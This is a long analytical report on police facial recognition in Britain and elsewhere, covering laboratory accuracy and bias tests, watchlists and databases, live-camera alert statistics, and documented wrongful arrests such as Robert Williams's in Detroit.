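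The first part of this defence reveals more than it seems to. Neither the Home Office nor the chiefs' council would tell Wilding and Boffey what the threshold is. But in the laboratory's table the program finds 99 percent or more of people only at 0.80 and below, where the false positive rate for Black women starts at 9.9 percent and rises steeply. So the "limited set of circumstances" probably includes the ordinary use of the system. (The formula would then predict a possible match in nearly every search, and police got one in only 56 percent. Poor images may score low against everyone, or the program may be one of those that don't follow the formula.)

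Human review is the better argument, because an officer who rejects a wrong face prevents most of the harm. The laboratory didn't test whether officers correct the program's bias, which it says was outside its scope. Review also can't make the burden equal, because Black women will have to rely on an officer's judgement more often if the program shows officers their faces more often.

### Three meanings of "equitable"

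According to the laboratory's report on Cognitec, a system counts as equitable if its performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is too small to be statistically significant, or if the variation makes no practical difference to the people affected. The first condition is met, for example, when the threshold is so high that there are no false positives.

The first is the strictest, if it covers both kinds of error. The laboratory's example covers only false positives. At a threshold of 0.90, Cognitec's program has none, and it still finds 98 percent of Asian people and 87 percent of Black people. The laboratory argues that a missed match generally does little harm to the person in the photograph, who is treated as not being in the database. That's right for a suspect, but it leaves out the victim of the crime, who may be more likely to belong to the same group as the offender.

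The second definition has a worse problem, because a difference is less likely to be statistically significant when fewer people are tested. A laboratory could find almost any system equitable by testing it on ten people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows this problem in a reasonably large sample. In 2022 the same volunteers had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each, during real operations. The laboratory ran the video through Corsight's program with a watchlist of 180,000 faces. At a threshold of 55, the program produced seven false alerts involving three people: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. The false positive rate was 0.54 percent for Black people and zero for white people. Seven alerts from three people are too few to establish a statistically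 significant difference, so the laboratory considers the program equitable at 55.

At 50 there were 21 false alerts involving ten people, the difference was significant, and Black women again had the highest rate, 2.67 percent. A pattern this clear at 50 probably persists at 55, and the test was probably too small to detect it. Still, the laboratory's verdict has some merit, because a higher threshold with few false alerts spares people of any race from being stopped.

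For Corsight the laboratory replaced its three definitions with one, under which any statistically significant variation must be inconsequential for the people affected. It judged this by guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by should set off a false alert. Police watchlists are much shorter than 180,000 faces, so the laboratory scaled its results down in proportion. At a threshold of 50, it expects a false alert for about 1 in 375 Black women with a watchlist of 18,000 faces and about 1 in 3,700 with one of 1,800. It therefore calls the program equitable with the shorter list but not the longer one.

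In both cases, Black women are more likely than everyone else to set off a false alert, by the same factor. The number of Black women it happens to does change, and that is sensible to care about, but most people would call it a measure of harm, not equity. The standard also comes from the police's own professional body, and police decide how long the list is.

These tests don't show whether Corsight's program is better than Cognitec's. Corsight's found 89 percent of the volunteers at a threshold of 55, but it was working from video of people walking along a street, sometimes in sunhats and sunglasses. Its results varied more by place than by group: it found 84 percent of volunteers on one day in Oxford Street and 93 percent on another in Piccadilly Circus. At the same threshold, with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 people, or about six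 for the roughly 35,000 people who walked past the cameras on one of the Oxford Street days.

### Who the police search for

A false positive in a police search points to someone in the database, so the National Physical Laboratory examined who would come up as the top wrong candidate. It found that this depended heavily on whose faces police were searching for.

When the laboratory gave every group an equal share of the searches and set the threshold at 0.70, Black women made up 37 percent of the top wrong candidates and white men 4 percent. When it weighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales from 2020 to 2022, Black women made up 9 percent and white men 29 percent. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect equitability more than the program's bias does.

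As arithmetic this is correct. Whether it is reassuring depends on what we compare the 9 percent with.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top wrong candidates, no threshold | Share of top wrong candidates, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
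| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

Black women account for 1 percent of the searches in this scenario and 9 percent of the wrong candidates. White men account for 69 percent of the searches and 29 percent of the wrong candidates. More white men are wrongly picked out because police search for far more of them, but each search for a Black woman produces far more wrong candidates on average. Part of this excess comes from the test database, which had as many Black women as white men. A real police database has far fewer Black women than white men, so the real figure for Black women should be lower.

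The table also shows that a threshold reduces the number of wrong candidates for everyone but makes the shares more unequal. With no threshold, every search returns someone, so each group is picked out roughly as often as police search for it. A threshold discards the least similar faces, which leaves many from the groups whose members the program confuses and fewer from the others.

The mix of searches also partly reflects police decisions about whom to stop and where to patrol. Black people make up 4 percent of the population in the census figures the laboratory uses but nearly 10 percent of arrests, and those decisions account for some of the gap. If the mix of searches matters more than the program, police forces are responsible for more of the inequality than a test of the software can detect, and replacing the software would not fix that part.

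### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new program from the French company Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports the same test with the same volunteers. Idemia uses a different scale from Cognitec. The highest score for a stranger was 3,051, and the lowest for a genuine match was 3,981. At any threshold between those scores, the program found everybody and had no false positives, so it worked equally well for all groups.

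Idemia's program still scores groups differently, and the differences appear as soon as the threshold leaves that range. At a threshold of 2,010, 9.1 percent of searches for Black women and 3.2 percent of searches for white women produced a false positive. At 7,727, the program found 90.2 percent of Black women and 96.0 percent of white men. These gaps are much smaller than Cognitec's. At settings where about 2 to 3 percent of all searches produced a false positive, the false positive rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women with Cognitec's program and between three and four times with Idemia's.

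In real use the gap between the two sets of scores will narrow, because a database of 19 million makes it more likely that some stranger will score high, and blurred CCTV frames lower the scores of genuine matches. The best current programs cope well with difficult pictures. Grother, of NIST, put a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people and searched for it with 15 programs from about 2023. They ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photograph showed him in sunglasses or with his head turned 60 degrees. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million people, and was in the top tier for fairness in false positives. That is the company's own summary, and it may have submitted a newer program than the one the Home Office bought.

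In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational tests of the new program early in 2026. Whether police now use it to search the national database is unconfirmed. If they do, its results will depend on where they set the threshold, the same kind of decision that the chiefs reversed in 2024. A threshold of 3,500 gave no false positives in the laboratory. If poor images make that setting miss too many suspects, forces will have the same reason as before to ask for a lower one. At 2,010, the laboratory's figures for Black women were almost as bad as Cognitec's at 0.80.

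## Databases, watchlists and cameras: who can be found

British police forces can start using a new program for searching custody photographs in 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Whatever threshold they set, it will find only people whose photographs the police already hold, so it won't find a burglar who has never been arrested but might return an innocent person who has.

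### Three kinds of database

| Database | Who is in it | How they got in | How they get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody photographs (UK) | People the police have arrested | Police photographed them at the station | People without a conviction can ask for deletion |
| Driving-licence and passport files | Most adults | They applied for a document | No practical way |
| Clearview AI | People pictured on the open web | The company copied the pictures | People in some places can ask, and must send a photograph |

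UK forces upload images of everyone they arrest to the Police National Database, as Police Professional's *Poor quality custody photos could lead to crimes not being detected* explains. In 2012 the High Court ruled that keeping these pictures was unlawful, because police treated people without a conviction in the same way as convicted people. Since 2017 people without a conviction have been able to ask for deletion, but many don't know this. More than a decade after the ruling, Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully* reported widely differing estimates of how many images were held unlawfully. A review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner spoke of "hundreds of thousands", while Fraser Sampson, then the commissioner for England and Wales, estimated in February 2023 that there were "probably several million". Police inspectors reported in November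 2026 that forces were still keeping custody photographs they should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

A person can also be in the database without being findable. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner warns that many of Police Scotland's pictures are of such low quality that searches may miss the people in them.

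Licence and passport files cover far more people. Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle of Georgetown University estimated in *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016) that police could search the faces of 117 million people, about half of US adults. At least 26 states let police search driving-licence photographs or request a search. Georgetown researchers found in 2022 that immigration officers had used facial recognition on the licence photographs of about a third of adults. Several states had by then begun offering licences to undocumented immigrants to make roads safer, which also gave immigration officers a way to find them. In Britain, figures obtained by the campaign groups Big Brother Watch and Privacy International show that police searches of passport photographs rose from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023.

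Clearview AI, a New York company, built its database by copying photographs from Facebook, news sites and millions of other web pages. It had about three billion pictures when Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* revealed its work with police in January 2020, and the company has since claimed more than 50 billion. People who stay off social media can still be in the database, because a friend, an employer or a local newspaper can post their picture. Anyone who wants the company to stop showing their face has to send it a photograph of themselves.

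A database like Clearview's is less tied to past policing than a file of mugshots, and it can help a defendant. Prosecutors in Florida charged Andrew Conlyn with vehicular homicide because they believed he had been driving when his friend died. His lawyer used Clearview to identify a passer-by from police video. The man confirmed that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the case. But Clearview also lets police search for people who have never had anything to do with them, and the company chose whom to include without asking anyone.

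### Equal errors, unequal results

A mugshot database can pass on past inequality even if the program makes no more mistakes with one group than with another. Suppose a city has a million adults, a tenth of them from a minority. Over the years, police have arrested and photographed 20 percent of the minority and 5 percent of the majority. Both groups shoplift at the same rate, and in one year police search for 10,000 thieves caught on camera. The program finds every thief whose photograph is in the database, and it has a one in 10 million chance of confusing any two strangers.

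| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Thieves on camera | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Residents in the database | 20,000 | 45,000 |
| Thieves the search identifies | 200 | 450 |
| False matches to people in the database | 20 | 45 |

The minority makes up 10 percent of the residents and of the thieves, but 31 percent of the people in the database, of the thieves identified and of the false matches. A minority thief is four times as likely to be caught this way as a majority thief. An innocent resident has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a false match if they belong to the minority and 1 in 20,000 if they don't. (Real thieves are more likely than their neighbours to have an earlier arrest, so police would identify more people from both groups.)

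The risk to innocent people depends on what we mean by erring equally. Real programs mostly confuse people with others of their own group. If the program in the example made only that kind of error, police would run 1,000 searches that could wrongly pick out a minority resident, and minority residents would face less than half the majority's risk. But if 31 percent of the searches were for minority suspects, matching the database, minority residents would face nearly twice the majority's risk. The gap in thieves identified stays fourfold as long as both groups steal equally often.

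A facial recognition search of a mugshot file finds only people who are already in it, so it can't add anyone new. It can lead to further arrests on their records, which officers and judges may later take into account.

### Do arrests become more unequal?

Thaddeus Johnson, a criminologist at Georgia State University, and colleagues tested this in a 2022 study of US police forces. After allowing for other differences between the places, they found that Black arrest rates were higher and white arrest rates lower where police used facial recognition, so the gap between the two was wider.

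This fits the example, but police forces that buy the software may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The study also counts all arrests, including those that didn't begin with a facial recognition search. Some forces hardly use the technology. *Politico* reported in 2023 that New Orleans police had run 15 searches in about ten months, 14 of them for Black suspects. Nine found no match, and three of the other six matches were wrong. Although the searches were very unequal, they led to only one arrest, which is too few to change the city's arrest rate.

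A 2024 study by Johnson and colleagues had a better design. It followed 268 US cities from 1997 to 2020 and compared changes in cities whose police had adopted the technology with changes in cities whose police had not yet done so. Homicide and other serious violence fell, and racial gaps in arrests for violent crimes did not widen. The evidence for a citywide effect on arrests is therefore mixed. The later study covers only violent offences, where police have less choice about whether to pursue a case, so it doesn't rule out a wider gap in arrests for shoplifting or drugs.

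### Counting live alerts

For live facial recognition, the police make a new database, called a watchlist, for each operation. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, says officers approve the watchlist and park a camera van at a place agreed in advance. When the system reports a match, officers nearby decide whether to stop the person. The Met says the system immediately deletes the data of anyone who doesn't match.

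Watchlists vary in length. The list at the Welsh ferry port of Holyhead grew from 1,942 faces in early November 2025 to 6,535 the following February (official table, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*). Watchlists also include people the police are not seeking to arrest. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) describes a registered sex offender whom a court had forbidden to hide his internet history. Cameras in Lewisham identified him in July 2025, officers found that he was using a private browser, and he was jailed for 20 months.

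Between September 2024 and September 2025 the Met set up its cameras 203 times and scanned more than three million faces. It got 2,077 alerts and made 962 arrests. Ten alerts pointed to the wrong person. Officers didn't stop four of those people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

The Met divides the ten false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gives a rate of 0.0003 percent. Dividing by the number of alerts gives 0.5 percent. The rate per face measures a passer-by's chance of being wrongly flagged on one walk past the cameras, while the rate per alert measures the chance that an alert an officer receives is wrong. The two rates diverged even further in a trial at London railway stations. By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces and had a single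 alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

| Cameras | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests | False alerts per million faces | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 962 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | – | 1 | 173 | 2 | under 1% |
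| Sussex, to January 2026 | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | – | 0 | 0% |
| London railway stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 100% |

The station cameras did as well as the Met's per face scanned. They did about as badly as possible per alert, but there was only one alert, so the percentage means little. They did worse than the Met's on this measure because fewer people on the watchlist walked past them. In Croydon, police made about one arrest for every 2,700 faces. At that rate, the 500,000 people scanned at stations by September would have led to more than 180 arrests. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that there were none, and that the trial cost £320,000. The watchlist may have been too short, or wanted people may have avoided the stations.

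According to South West Londoner, the share of the Met's facial recognition alerts that were false fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. Better software explains part of the fall, but the share also falls when a watchlist includes more people who are likely to pass the cameras.

Neither rate counts false negatives, the cases where a wanted person walks past and the system raises no alert. Nobody finds out about these misses, so only a test with volunteers, like those run by the National Physical Laboratory, can measure how often they happen.

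Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that "any demographic imbalances observed are not statistically significant", but its numbers don't support that reassurance. Even a small sample can show a large difference. Black people are 13.5 percent of Londoners. If they were 40 percent of the people scanned, eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on them by chance only about once in 80 tries. Chance would be a plausible explanation if they were about half of the people scanned. The exact share is unknown because the system doesn't record the ethnicity of everyone who passes, and the mix of faces on the watchlist may also have contributed to the imbalance.

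Police defend the cameras mainly by pointing to arrests. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports about 2,500 in London since the start of 2024. The Home Office adds that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 percent from the year before. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence because it comes from a single area, with no comparison to similar places without cameras.

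### Where the cameras and checks fall

The Met says it sends the vans to crime hotspots, and in the year to September 2025 they went to all 32 London boroughs. It chose Croydon for the fixed cameras because the area has a high crime rate and the vans had been there before, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. More than 60 percent of the people arrested there had committed their offences in Croydon. The next fixed cameras are due in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, as Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* reports.

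Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, calculated that more than half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas where the share of Black residents was above the London average. That figure alone doesn't show that police choose locations by race, because recorded crime could lead them to the same places. But recorded crime partly reflects where police already patrol. A Croydon resident who has done nothing wrong also gets scanned more often than a Richmond resident, however police choose the locations.

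Thousands of Amnesty International volunteers looked through street-level photographs of New York City's intersections and counted more than 25,000 surveillance cameras. Amnesty reported in 2022 that in the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, areas with a larger share of non-white residents had more cameras. Areas where police stopped and frisked more people also had more. The count covers cameras whose footage police could run through facial recognition, but it doesn't measure how often they did so. The pattern doesn't extend to all five boroughs, which suggests that business districts attract cameras too.

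In a handheld facial recognition check, an officer chooses whom to scan. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports figures, obtained by Big Brother Watch under freedom of information law, on every handheld check the force made in 2025. Officers photographed 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten, with a smartphone, and the NeoFace program searched for them in custody photographs and other databases. Ethnic minorities made up 24 percent of the people checked, compared with about 7 percent of the area's residents and 11 percent of those arrested.

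Those percentages mean that an ethnic minority resident was about four times as likely as a white resident to be checked. Measured against arrests, the ratio is about two and a half. If the checks had matched the arrest figure, about 30 of the 271 people would have been from ethnic minorities. There were about 65, which is too many to put down to chance. Location could explain some of the difference. South Wales includes Cardiff, where about a fifth of residents are from ethnic minorities, and valleys where almost everyone is white. If officers made most of the checks in Cardiff, 24 percent would be much less surprising, so a breakdown by town would help.

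The force accepted that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality". It said that the checks were few, the technology was new and each check depended on the circumstances officers faced, and that supervisors, advisory groups and outside panels would continue to review its approach. About one in ten checks was for a possible missing person, and officers identified a dead person about once a fortnight. Of the cases where the search found a match, 48 percent led to an arrest and a third led to no further action.

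Other forces are adopting the same tool. Big Brother Watch (2026) reported in November that 100 Met officers were trying handheld checks on London's streets. The group also objects that each check in Wales searches custody photographs that it says police hold unlawfully, so someone who was arrested but never convicted can still come up as a match on an officer's phone.

### Systems aimed at particular people

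In these British examples police mostly search for named suspects. Some governments begin with a group and build the database around it.

In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, police use a platform that connects identity records, checkpoints and cameras. Hussain (2026) notes in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* that the platform links people's identity cards to their physical characteristics and checks for behaviour the authorities regard as a threat to stability. In February 2019 the Dutch security researcher Victor Gevers found that SenseNets, a Chinese facial recognition company, had left a database open on the internet. It held the names, identity numbers and addresses of more than 2.5 million people, most of them apparently in Xinjiang, who didn't have to be suspected of anything to be included. In the previous 24 hours the database had logged about 6.7 million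 locations, with labels such as "mosque" and "hotel".

In the Israeli-occupied West Bank, soldiers built a database by photographing Palestinians. *The Washington Post* reported in November 2021 that units in Hebron had competed for prizes for taking the most pictures with an app called Blue Wolf, which displayed a colour indicating whether to detain the person. In 2023 Amnesty described a related system at checkpoints in the city that stored the face of any Palestinian it didn't recognise. Israeli settlers in Hebron don't go through those checkpoints. *The New York Times* reported in March 2024 that Israeli forces were looking for people linked to Hamas in Gaza with software from Corsight, whose program British police cameras also use. Soldiers detained the poet Mosab Abu Toha after the system picked him out in a crowd at a checkpoint, and released him two days later. Israel's army said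 it tried to minimise harm to uninvolved people in its operations.

Moscow's police have used the city's cameras against protesters. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin took a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the metro. Police found pictures of this on Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had probably used facial recognition, which Russia did not deny. The same year, Reuters reported from a review of more than 2,000 court cases that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Sania and colleagues compare the metro's system, Sfera, with five others.

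In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban the Budapest Pride march and use facial recognition to identify people who went anyway, with fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Organisers estimated that well over 100,000 people marched in June, and the police said in July that they would not fine them. Anyone who stayed at home because of the threat still missed the march, and a low turnout would have made the fines easier to impose.

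In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that US immigration officers were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a photographed face with about 200 million stored images. Many of those come from border crossings, so travellers and immigrants are included because the government required a photograph. According to an internal document published later that year, people could not refuse a scan and the government would keep the pictures for 15 years, even those of US citizens. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security listed the supplier as NEC, the Japanese company that makes the NeoFace program used in South Wales. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit that month that officers had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. The South Wales force made 271 checks in a year and, when asked, publishes a breakdown of the people it checked. No similar breakdown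 exists for the American app, although US officers also choose whom to scan.

### Misread and over-watched

In *Dark Matters*, Simone Browne links biometrics to the lantern laws of colonial New York. She argues that technology built around white faces can fail to register Black people while the police watch them closely. Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, makes a similar argument in *Race After Technology* (2019), using the term "coded exposure" for the way some technologies fail to detect Black people and others make them far too visible.

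Software that recognises a person badly can make them harder to track, but it can also mistake them for someone else. Lost detail in a dark face causes false negatives, which can help someone on a watchlist avoid being identified. False positives, which send officers to the wrong people, occur when the software represents different people's faces too similarly. How often anyone is exposed to either error depends on where the cameras are and who is in the database.

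Suppose members of one group walk past police cameras twice as often as everyone else, and each time the software is three times as likely to mistake them for someone on the watchlist. On average, they will get six times as many false alerts. Perfect software would end the false alerts, but the group would still be scanned twice as often. This is why Benjamin is sceptical of campaigns to make technology recognise Black people better without asking who will use it.

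The British figures support both parts of the claim, but unequally. Cognitec's results for Black women and the eight false alerts in London are evidence of misreading, and the South Wales checks are evidence of watching. But there were only ten false alerts in total among three million scans, so in London today scanning affects far more people than misidentification does. How harmful the scanning is remains disputed. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch says the cameras risk making London feel "like an open prison", while the Met points to surveys in which four in five Londoners support them, with majorities in every borough and demographic group. People in high-crime areas are also more likely to be victims of crime, and some of them want the cameras there.

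Browne and Benjamin write mainly about Black people in North America, and their pairing doesn't fit every case. Xinjiang's police have good reason to want software that recognizes Uyghur faces accurately, and Chinese companies train on large numbers of Chinese faces. If the program there makes few mistakes, it will spare some people a wrongful stop but make it harder for everyone else to visit a mosque unnoticed.

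## From a match to an arrest: how officers use the result

### One arrest in Detroit

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. A security camera filmed him from above in poor light, and the shop's security contractor gave the police a copy of the video. Five months later a Michigan State Police analyst searched a still from the video against the state's photo database, which includes driving licence photos as well as mugshots. About 580 agencies and their subdivisions have access to it, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

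Records from the lawsuit that followed show that the software returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in the suburbs, ranked ninth. The analyst picked it out and sent the detectives a report marked in capital letters as an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest.

The detective's next step was a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's. Police showed it to an employee of the security contractor, who had never seen the thief in person and knew him only from the video. She chose Williams, and the detective applied for an arrest warrant. A magistrate can issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. Williams's suit, as ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes it, alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving things out. (The ACLU,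 the American Civil Liberties Union, represented him.)

In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for thirty hours in a dirty, overcrowded cell, according to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*. During questioning he held the still next to his face to prove that it showed someone else. Prosecutors dropped the case about two weeks later. His was the first publicly known wrongful arrest from a false match.

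The analyst, the detective, the witness and the magistrate each had a chance to stop Williams's arrest. Only the analyst saw the whole list, on which the software ranked eight people as more similar to the thief than Williams.

### Why the line-up confirmed nothing

Police use a line-up to test a suspicion. If a tip leads them to suspect a man, they put his photograph among photographs of five people they know to be innocent. If the tip is wrong, he has no particular reason to look like the offender, and a witness who guesses will pick him about one time in six.

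A facial recognition search turns up a suspect because he looks like the offender. If police then put him in a lineup, he will probably look more like the offender than the other five people do, even if he is innocent, so the witness is likely to choose him.

Suppose police hold line-ups for 100 suspects, half of them guilty, and witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 70 percent of the time. The remaining numbers, also invented, illustrate the effect of starting with a lookalike.

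| How police found the suspects | Chance that a witness picks an innocent suspect | Guilty people picked | Innocent people picked | Share of picks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | 10% | 35 | 5 | 88% |
| Facial recognition | 50% | 35 | 25 | 58% |

Police who started with tips learn a lot from the witness, but for those who started with a facial recognition search, the witness's evidence raises the probability that they have the right person only from 50 to 58 percent.

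Williams's line-up was weaker still. A victim who met the robber may remember his height or voice, but this witness had seen the thief only on video. She compared the footage with Williams's photograph, as the software had already done, so her choice added almost no evidence. A fingerprint or phone record would have been independent evidence, because it could have cleared Williams however much he looked like the thief.

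### What Detroit agreed to

In May 2024 Detroit's city council approved a $300,000 payment to Williams, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) required the city to enforce a new police directive on facial recognition, but the city admitted no liability.

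WXYZ, a Detroit television station, listed the agreement's main rules. Police may not arrest anyone solely on a search result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. Before holding a line-up based on a search, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they have used facial recognition. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

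The rule about line-ups matters most. A ban on arrests based on a match "alone" would not have protected Williams, because the detective also had a witness.

Detroit police told Michigan Public that they had changed their rules after Williams's arrest, and that a search result now needed three independent sign-offs. But they still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Metro Times also counts the arrest of Michael Oliver, the city's other known victim, as a failure of the newer policies. That seems wrong, since police arrested Oliver in July 2019, before they arrested Williams.

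The agreement also required the police to review their cases from 2017 to 2023. If they find an arrest made without independent evidence, they must tell a prosecutor, according to Fortune (2024). This is one of the few attempts to look for victims who never complained.

### How many others

No US agency keeps a count of wrongful arrests from facial recognition. The Federation of American Scientists' report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen on 10 June 2026. The difference may be due to what each source counted as much as to when it counted.

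| Person arrested | Accusation | Evidence against the match | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | Stealing watches | The still showed another man | 30 hours |
| Christopher Gatlin, St Louis | Assault | None sought; the photograph showed a hooded, half-hidden face | 17 months |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | Carjacking | The woman on the video wasn't pregnant | 11 hours |
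| Trevis Williams, New York | Public lewdness | He was eight inches taller than the suspect | Over two days |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee | Bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota | She had never been to North Dakota | Nearly six months |
| A man named Dillon, Florida | Luring a child in Jacksonville Beach | He was more than 300 miles away | – |

FAS describes the Gatlin, Woodruff and Lipps cases, and The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes the New York case. Most of the evidence in the third column was easy to get. Lipps's bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee, but by the time anyone acted on them she had lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills.

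In most of the known cases, officers relied on a match despite a warning that it was only a lead, according to a letter from the ACLU of Maryland to the state's police. A *Washington Post* investigation in January 2025 found 15 police departments in 12 states that had arrested people after a match without independent evidence. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, takes this as another reason to ban police use of the technology altogether. Even in a biometrics trade publication, McConvey (2026) faults Jacksonville police for treating candidate matches as probable cause, in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

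Not all of the known victims are Black. Harvey Murphy, a white man, sued in January 2024 over his arrest for a robbery at a Houston sunglasses shop, and Lipps is white too. Some accounts still say that every victim was Black, which was true only of the earliest cases. Most of the known victims are Black, though, and Black people are about 14 percent of the US population, so we would expect only one or two among nine people chosen at random. Higher false positive rates, the make-up of mugshot databases and the choice of whom police search for could all contribute.

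A dozen cases is few compared with the arrests that began with a search. New York's police alone made 2,878 in their first five years with the technology, according to FAS. Witnesses also picked innocent people out of line-ups long before the software existed. But these are only the cases that came to light, mostly because the person had a good alibi and a lawyer. Phil Mayor, a lawyer for Williams, told Fortune that people whom police charge after a face search and a line-up "often face significant pressure to plead guilty", and anyone who did so would count as a success in the statistics.

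### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, ruled on a case that involved no line-up. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for relying solely on facial recognition.

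Judge Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused at this stage to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued personally unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer had argued that Osorio hadn't shown any such breach. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he settled on Osorio.

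The ruling only lets the lawsuit go ahead. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, no court has yet decided the facts, and a district judge's opinion doesn't bind other courts. The ruling is also narrower than Detroit's rules. An officer who shows a witness the candidate's photograph can say he has more than the software's conclusion, and another judge would have to decide whether such a line-up counts as corroboration, though for the reasons above it mostly shouldn't.

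### What the British inspectors found

Police in England and Wales are also supposed to treat a search result only as a lead. On 11 November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects them, published a report on how they use retrospective facial recognition (RFR). Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny. Others knew but didn't make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took what the inspectors call "inappropriate investigative action".

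Inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred probe images and images with several faces. Because forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, some of the faces on the candidate lists should not have been there.

The inspectorate had earlier urged forces to use the technology more, according to Biometric Update. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that in August 2026 the data protection regulator's audits also found that police complied with the rules better in live facial recognition than in retrospective searches.

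Even a "small number" of cases could involve many people. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match, according to inspectorate figures relayed by CaraComp (2026), which sells face-comparison software. If one in a thousand of those led officers to arrest the wrong person, there would be about 216 such arrests a year. The true rate is unknown, partly because officers don't always record that they used a search. Ben Russell, who leads on the technology for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police remain committed to using facial recognition responsibly, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

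### Does a human check catch the mistakes?

Police answer most criticism of the software, including the bias in searches of the national database, by saying that trained people review its results. That defence depends on how well people review them.

People are worse at checking the software's matches than most of us would guess. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, a 2015 study by David White and colleagues, tested them with the kind of candidate lists that Australian passport officers check for fraud. Volunteers decided whether any face on a list was the person in a new photograph. They made mistakes on more than half of the lists for adults, and did worse with children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. A group of specialist facial examiners with long training were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

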